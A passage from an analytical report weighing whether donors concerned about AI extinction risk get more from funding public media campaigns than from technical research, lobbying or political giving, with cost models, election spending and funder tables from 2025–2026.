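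The election results are mixed for campaigns about extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said on election night that tech titans build bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction". But he was attacking billionaires, and most of the year's arguments were about data centres, jobs and inequality. Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, while dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to technology companies. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, it will be harder to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, plus House approval and the president's signature.

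Opponents of a law need to win at only one of those stages, so the industry can lose many elections and still block laws it opposes. But it can't count on the candidates it supports. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What an extra dollar buys against an opponent

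The formula for the cost of a changed mind assumes that nobody answers the campaign. A simple model that economists use for contests shows what happens when somebody does. Suppose the result depends on each side's share of the total spending:

*share = own spending ÷ (own spending + opponent's spending)*

Take a campaign with $8 million, the most that Protect What's Human was due to spend, and give it another $1 million.

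| Opponent's spending | Share before | Share after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 88.9% | 90.0% | 1.1 |
| $8 million | 50.0% | 52.9% | 2.9 |
| $54 million | 12.9% | 14.3% | 1.4 |

The extra million raises a campaign's share of spending most in an even contest, and about half as much against an opponent the size of Leading the Future. If the opponent in the even contest adds a million too, both sides are back at 50% and each has wasted its money. Nobody knows how shares of spending translate into opinions or votes. Still, the model explains why a race like Bores's can draw over $20 million. Each side's extra dollar looks worthwhile if the other side's spending stays fixed, but both sides keep spending more.

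In the model, opposing advertisements pull opinion in opposite directions, which fits opinions about a candidate or a bill. But advertisements from both sides make people think about AI. Since several times as many Americans support regulating AI as oppose it, anything that draws their attention to the subject may favour regulation, whoever paid for it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters. Bores said much the same about the money used against him, though a losing candidate has a motive to believe this. An industry group that accepts this reasoning will attack its opponents over something other than AI.

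Opposition can also reduce the other side's funding. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. If the fight over Bores caused Brockman's decision, the $15 million Public First spent on the losing side deprived its opponent of $25 million. That calculation is generous to Public First, because Leading the Future was becoming unpopular for other reasons too, and no funder could have planned on Brockman's withdrawal.

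Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October and says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. A funder should plan for that reserve as well as the industry's current spending, because a campaign that starts to work will draw that money in. This is a reason to campaign where the industry isn't yet active, such as in a state where a bill is pending and no one is advertising against it. The vote has to be soon, though, or the campaign's effect may fade before it happens.

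## Funding campaigns compared with technical and policy work

The organisations that advertised about AI in 2026 could have spent the money on researchers or lobbyists instead. Nobody has measured what a dollar achieves in each use. But the campaigns on vaccines, smoking and elections provide values for most of the terms in the cost formula, which is enough to estimate roughly how many opinions a media budget would change.

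### What $10 million of media would buy

The table applies the formula to a $10 million campaign aimed at American adults.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per person reached | 33 cents | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| Persuasion effect (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.55 | 3 |
| Share of the effect left after some months | One-tenth | One-third | Two-thirds |
| **People reached** | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
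| **People persuaded** | 30,000 | 275,000 | 3 million |
| **People still persuaded after some months** | 3,000 | 92,000 | 2 million |
| **Cost per person persuaded** | $330 | $36 | $3.30 |
| **Cost per person still persuaded** | $3,300 | $109 | $5 |

The first three rows are assumptions:

- **Price.** Protect What's Human had at most 33 cents for each adult in its five states, and the 2012 *Tips* campaign cost about 20 cents per American adult. Using these figures treats every adult as reached, which is generous. The 10 cents is a guess. The vaccine campaigns paid under 2 cents, but at that price $10 million would reach 500 million people, nearly twice the number of American adults.
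- **Effect.** The vaccine advertisements raised willingness to get vaccinated by 0.1 points and favourable answers in general by 0.55. Campaigns on ballot measures moved support by about 3.
- **Share left.** Two-thirds of the effect of Scott Alexander's essays on AI risk remained after a month. The middle value is half of that, and the pessimistic one is a guess prompted by the Texas advertisements, which had almost no effect a week later. No experiment on AI messages has followed people for longer than a month.

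The persuasion effect matters most. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other two at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | People still persuaded, pessimistic value | People still persuaded, optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 55,000 | 183,000 |
| Effect | 17,000 | 500,000 |
| Share left | 28,000 | 183,000 |

A funder can run an experiment to estimate a campaign's effect more precisely before buying airtime. At the $1.57 per participant that Noah Wilson paid, an experiment large enough to detect a 3-point effect costs about $14,000. Detecting a 0.55-point effect takes about 130,000 people in each group and costs about $400,000, or 4% of the campaign's budget. That is expensive for a survey, but far less than the funder would lose by spending the other 96% on a campaign that doesn't work.

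The figures in the optimistic column are unlikely to all hold at once, because a campaign usually has to pay more per person to find a persuadable audience. Even if they did, the 2 million people would be only 0.8% of American adults. The estimate doesn't count any gain in salience.

Online video might do better than these prices suggest, but it is hard to scale up. At the cost of the second AI in Context video, $10 million would pay for 57 more. There may not be 57 teams able to make such a video, or an audience of 2.7 million for each.

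### What it would buy in research and policy

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind that year's extinction statement, put the cost of a talented research scientist at $500,000 a year and assumed $50,000 a year for a doctoral student. In its appeal *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development*, the German nonprofit COAI Research asks for €90,000 for each doctoral position in 2026.

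Leading research groups now operate on a larger scale than public campaigns. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes recent grants by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is to receive $160 million. Part of this money pays for computing power and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

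Advocacy groups are small by comparison. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post for the protest group PauseAI US, lists the group's yearly budget as $440,000 and its staff as three people. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a 2026 post, reports that the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025.

| Use of $10 million | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
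| Research scientists | $500,000 a year | 20 scientist-years |
| Doctoral researchers | $50,000 to about $100,000 a year | 100 to 200 researcher-years |
| A grant like Redwood's | $35 million a year | Less than 4 months |
| Staff of a small advocacy group, with overheads | $147,000 a year | 68 staff-years |
| Lobbying like that of the Center's political arm | $310,000 a year | 32 years |

These figures count only what the money buys, and 20 scientist-years may produce a breakthrough or nothing anyone uses. But they show that $10 million is small compared with spending on technical research and very large compared with spending on AI safety lobbying.

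Policy work may also run out of useful ways to spend money. If half of the 68 staff-years went to people who each briefed two legislators a week for 40 weeks, they would hold about 2,700 briefings, or five for every member of Congress. Legislators would probably stop giving the group their attention before it had spent its money. A ControlAI campaigner's account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, opens with a section titled "Attention is All You Need". Some of the $10 million would therefore have to go to drafting and analysing bills, which needs experts who are hard to hire quickly.

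### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, which runs training programmes itself, tried in 2023 to compare programmes for students on a single scale. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the peak of their productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work gets a higher or lower weight:

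*QARYs per participant = type of researcher × ability × sum over a career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)*

For example, an hour of a professor's time counts ten times as much as an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time counts a tenth as much as the scientist's. Research done a year later counts 20% less.

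In the Center's simplest example, a $200,000 programme enrols 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Without the programme they would do research irrelevant to safety. If careers last 58 years and later work counts in full, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The programme adds 11.6, which is 58 per $1 million. The full model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
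|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| A summer course on machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| The Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

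The Center estimated that one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. It assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and worked on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs before discounts.

The Center warned that most of its inputs were quick first guesses, and it had not discussed its Atlas Fellowship inputs with the programme's main organisers. When it varied background inputs such as labour costs and job prospects, nearly all the results changed by less than a factor of about three. Other assumptions matter far more. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research cut the result for stipends from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340. Two reasonable people who disagree about which research is relevant could get results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

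QARYs are still useful for comparing training programmes, since many of the doubtful assumptions affect every programme, but they don't help much with advertising. Abramovitch and Chen hoped eventually to compare videos with training, research and lobbying, but there is no basis for converting viewer-minutes into QARYs.

Recruitment is a partial exception, because a $10 million campaign would match 20 scientist-years if it led four equally good people, who would otherwise have worked on something else, to spend five years each on safety research. Somebody would still have to pay their salaries. This method also gives no value to viewers who become worried voters, which is the result most campaigns want. Including voters would require three unknown quantities: how much each voter raises the chance of a law, how much the law lowers the risk of catastrophe, and how much a QARY lowers that risk.

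### A break-even test

A funder who can't estimate these quantities can still ask how large a campaign's effect on a particular law would need to be:

*break-even rise in the law's chance = risk removed by the alternative ÷ risk removed by the law*

Suppose $10 million of technical research would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, and a law would lower it by 1 percentage point. To match the research, a $10 million campaign for the law would have to raise its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. The table repeats this calculation with other invented values.

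| The law would lower extinction risk by | Break-even rise if the research lowers risk by 0.001 points | Break-even rise if the research lowers risk by 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points |
| 1 point | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 5 points | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |

Someone who expects the law to work well should therefore accept a campaign with a very small chance of changing the outcome, but should require a much higher chance if they expect the law to be weak or easy to evade. If the alternative is lobbying for the same law, the law's effect on risk is the same for both options, so the choice depends only on which spending does more to raise the chance that the law passes.

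The charity researcher Michael Dickens has come closest to estimating that. In *Writing Your Representatives*, he calculates how many messages from constituents it takes, on average, to change the outcome of a vote. He estimates 17,000 messages for the Michigan legislature, at a median cost of $440,000, and 2.2 million for Congress, at a median cost of $58 million. He does not rate any of the evidence as strong.

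*Writing Your Representatives* explains that the best evidence on whether messages to legislators change their votes comes from two randomised trials by Daniel Bergan, one of them with Richard Cole. Volunteers sent messages about a coming bill to randomly chosen state legislators, who then voted for it significantly more often than the others. In the Michigan trial, with Cole, the difference was about 12 percentage points. Members of Congress get far more messages than state legislators do, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

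Dickens's figures imply that a message costs about $26. If a campaign's effect rises in proportion to the number of messages, $10 million would raise a bill's chance in Congress by about 17 points, which easily passes most versions of the test. But advertisements may produce far fewer messages for the money:

| Assumption | Messages from $10 million | Rise in a bill's chance in Congress |
|---|---|---|
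| Dickens's implied price of $26 | 380,000 | 17 points |
| Middle estimate; 1 in 100 of those persuaded writes | 2,750 | 0.1 points |
| Pessimistic estimate; 1 in 1,000 of those persuaded writes | 30 | 0.001 points |

So the campaign's value depends heavily on how many viewers take action, which few AI campaigns have measured. Dickens also estimates that $10 million could change more than 20 votes in a state legislature like Michigan's but only about a sixth of a vote in Congress. State campaigns would lose this advantage if Congress stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws.

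A similar figure for lobbying would help. ControlAI's record in Britain suggests that meetings win signatures, though not necessarily votes. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four randomised experiments on lobbying by advocacy groups in two state legislatures and found no effect in any of them. Dickens thinks lobbying could beat message campaigns under some conditions and that both may beat alignment research. With so little evidence, a funder could reasonably prioritise either lobbying or message campaigns.

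### The case for campaigns

Supporters of campaigns argue that legislators act on the issues their voters care about. *Talking to Congress*, an online review of contact between constituents and Congress, cites a 2015 dissertation by Abernathy that found members "highly responsive to constituency opinion on salient political issues". Trippenbach and colleagues add that the technology lobby will probably get its way while AI remains a low priority for voters, and point to the cryptocurrency industry's success in Washington. PauseAI, a group active in more than 15 countries, held a conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

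Sceptics can reply that a request for more public support can also be a polite refusal. California and New York passed laws on advanced AI in 2025, when few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, so a determined sponsor can sometimes succeed without public pressure. Campaigners answer that those laws were modest. Dickens considers them far too weak to prevent extinction, and a stronger law would meet more resistance.

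The industry's spending is another argument for campaigns. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* contrasts the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's political arm with the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Its example is the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". The Senate passed the Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

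The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the more than 500 organisations that lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025 did not all want the same thing. The GAIN AI Act example also supports hiring lobbyists at least as well as buying advertisements, since negotiators removed the act at a stage of lawmaking that few voters follow. A campaigner would reply that the negotiators were able to remove it because so few voters were following.

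Campaigners also say that policy experts write good proposals which politicians have no reason to adopt. A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose a law passes only if a workable bill is ready and enough voters want it, and that the two are independent:

*chance of the law = chance that a bill is ready × chance that there is enough demand*

If there is a 20% chance that a bill is ready and a 10% chance that there is demand for it, the law has a 2% chance. Raising the chance of demand to 15% brings this to 3%, while raising the chance of readiness to 25% brings it only to 2.5%. If the costs of improving them are similar, a funder should spend on whichever is less likely. At present bills seem easier to find than demand for them, but a serious AI accident could reverse that within a week, and earlier spending on drafting would then look well judged.

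Finally, publicity attracts talent. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own shortage of staff is the main limit on its impact. If money is plentiful and people are scarce, a campaign that attracts a few excellent recruits may be worth more than another research grant. But an organisation can recruit more cheaply by approaching candidates directly. The Center for AI Safety's estimates favoured small stipends for undergraduates, and finding undergraduates who study machine learning doesn't require a national audience. National publicity may still attract people whom such programmes overlook, such as experienced lawyers, civil servants and diplomats.

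With the Center's 20% annual discount, research done ten years from now counts about a tenth as much as research done today. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks possible, most programmes for students will take effect too late. A campaign can take effect within weeks, but that is an advantage only if there is a decision to influence.

### The case against campaigns

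Most Americans already favour regulating AI, so critics question what more a campaign could persuade them of. Campaigners reply that they want to raise the issue's salience or win support for a particular bill. This is a fair answer, but it makes their evidence less relevant, since nearly all the experiments with AI messages measured belief or concern rather than salience or support for a bill. A campaign that aims to raise salience should tell its funders how it will measure salience.

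The effect of events on public awareness is a more serious problem for the case for funding campaigns. The rise in awareness of extinction risk between December 2025 and August 2026, if it held for the whole country, covered nearly 300 times as many as the 92,000 people left persuaded in the middle estimate. A funder might reasonably decide to spend nothing on media and wait for the next incident.

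PauseAI argues that a surge of public interest helps only a movement that already exists. It borrows the idea from Mark and Paul Engler, writers on protest who call such a surge a "moment of the whirlwind". This is a good argument for keeping a small organisation running, with a list of supporters and a draft bill ready, but a weak one for heavy advertising in quiet months. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. A funder could pay for that kind of group now and keep most of the media budget for the weeks after an incident or before a vote. Nobody has tested whether advertisements work better at such times, and they might get lost in the news.

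Campaigns could also turn AI safety into a partisan cause. The nanotechnology experiments showed that the same information can make people with different values disagree more, and Democrats already seem more worried about AI than Republicans. One response is to fund messengers whom conservatives trust. Humans First Action, a conservative populist group, held town hall meetings in ten cities across six states. This approach may keep some Republicans supportive, but a group can't prevent a president from attacking its cause or the other party from adopting it. Private briefings carry less of this risk because they give party leaders less reason to take sides publicly.

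Critics also worry that public fear will lead to bad laws. After Chernobyl, Italy closed its nuclear power stations, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons. In November 2026, American voters could restrict data centres but not the training of dangerous models. Dickens thinks imperfect rules can still be useful first steps. For example, protecting whistleblowers could help expose dangerous behaviour at AI companies, and monitoring computing power would make a later shutdown easier.

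Such rules are technical, though, and a 30-second advertisement can't explain them. PauseAI accepts that a movement needs one simple demand and leaves the detailed proposals to policy organisations. That division of labour is sensible if those organisations are involved when legislators write the bill. If a campaign succeeds before the organisations are ready, its supporters may get whatever is easiest to pass.

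### Do warnings advertise AI?

Some critics believe that warnings about AI help the companies that build it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Anyone who believes AI could do that will also believe it can handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, does not accuse the people giving the warnings of lying. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio argues that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public.

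His own research gives some reason to doubt this. In more than 70 television commercials for AI, he found themes of efficiency and helping people build businesses. If danger sold subscriptions, companies would presumably advertise it more often. Anthropic's World Cup commercial did advertise danger, but many viewers online laughed at it. Ordinary customers also have reasons to avoid a product they think might kill them.

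The argument is stronger for investors and governments. An investor may take "too powerful to control" as a sign that the company will make a lot of money, and an official may want their own country to build the technology first. But investors also dislike regulation, so a warning that comes with a credible demand for a law might lower a company's value. Campaigners could test the argument by adding survey questions, such as whether people would pay for an AI product, buy shares in its maker or want the government to speed up development. If more people answered yes as concern rose, that would support Serazio's argument.

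### Where funders have put their money

Funding for AI safety is growing very fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they may give in 2026. Many of the figures are the compiler's estimates. For instance, the compiler reached the $350 million figure for Longview Philanthropy by doubling the amount that a total on Longview's website rose in the first half of the year.

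| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

Including the smaller funders raises the total from about $550 million to about $1.8 billion, although the list counts some grants twice. A $10 million campaign would be less than 1% of the 2026 figure. Spending that money on research instead would probably make little difference to a field that is already struggling to hire, unless the donor knows of a good project that the large funders have missed.

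By its own figures, Coefficient Giving granted $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to grant over $1 billion in 2026, covering technical safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than $150 million of the 2025 grants. The large grants described in Coefficient Giving's update went to research and analysis, and it gives no separate total for public campaigns. However, its *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* invites applications for media and communications projects.

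*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* claims that only three of 158 Coefficient Giving grants in 2025 were for policy. That count is too low, since a commenter named five more large policy grants. The post also says that Coefficient Giving worries about its reputation when it funds political work. It cites a January 2025 post by Benjamin Todd on the 80,000 Hours site, which said the funder had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation.

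The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has been more willing to support advocacy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.3 million in grants, including $777,000 for the same think tank. Six groups that work largely on public communication or advocacy were to receive $5.9 million, about a sixth of the total:

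| Group | Recommended |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,607,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 |
| Civic AI Security Program | $600,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 |

MIRI also does policy research, so not all of this money pays for campaigns, and $1.4 million of MIRI's award depends on other donors also giving. Two of MIRI's leaders sat on the main panel of advisers, but that panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, and nearly all the rest came from a separate panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute another $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

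80,000 Hours has backed public communication with its own staff, by expanding the team behind AI in Context.

Among individual donors, Dickens has published his reasoning in the most detail. His main gift in 2024 went to PauseAI US, which was again his favourite tax-deductible option in 2025. He thinks policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. He also thinks no existing plan to prevent extinction looks likely to work, and that campaigning for a global ban on unsafe AI is the least bad plan. In principle he prefers talking to policymakers and drafting laws to holding protests, but he finds it hard to tell which lobbying groups are any good. He thinks letter-writing campaigns may be the most valuable thing PauseAI US does. He declined to rate video projects because he didn't know how to evaluate them.

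Others would spend the money on elections. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, has estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* repeats his estimate without verifying it.

American tax law also affects these choices. Charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby freely, but donors can't deduct gifts to them and most foundations can't easily fund them. A person with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs them $658,750. At the same personal cost, they could give a 501(c)(4) only $658,750, so it would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much per dollar to be the better choice.

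A campaign that teaches the public about AI risk in general can be run as a charity and raise money from foundations. If its advertisements name a bill and ask viewers to contact their representatives, they usually count as lobbying, which charities can do only within limits. This is a disadvantage for funders, because these advertisements are the most likely to produce letters to representatives.
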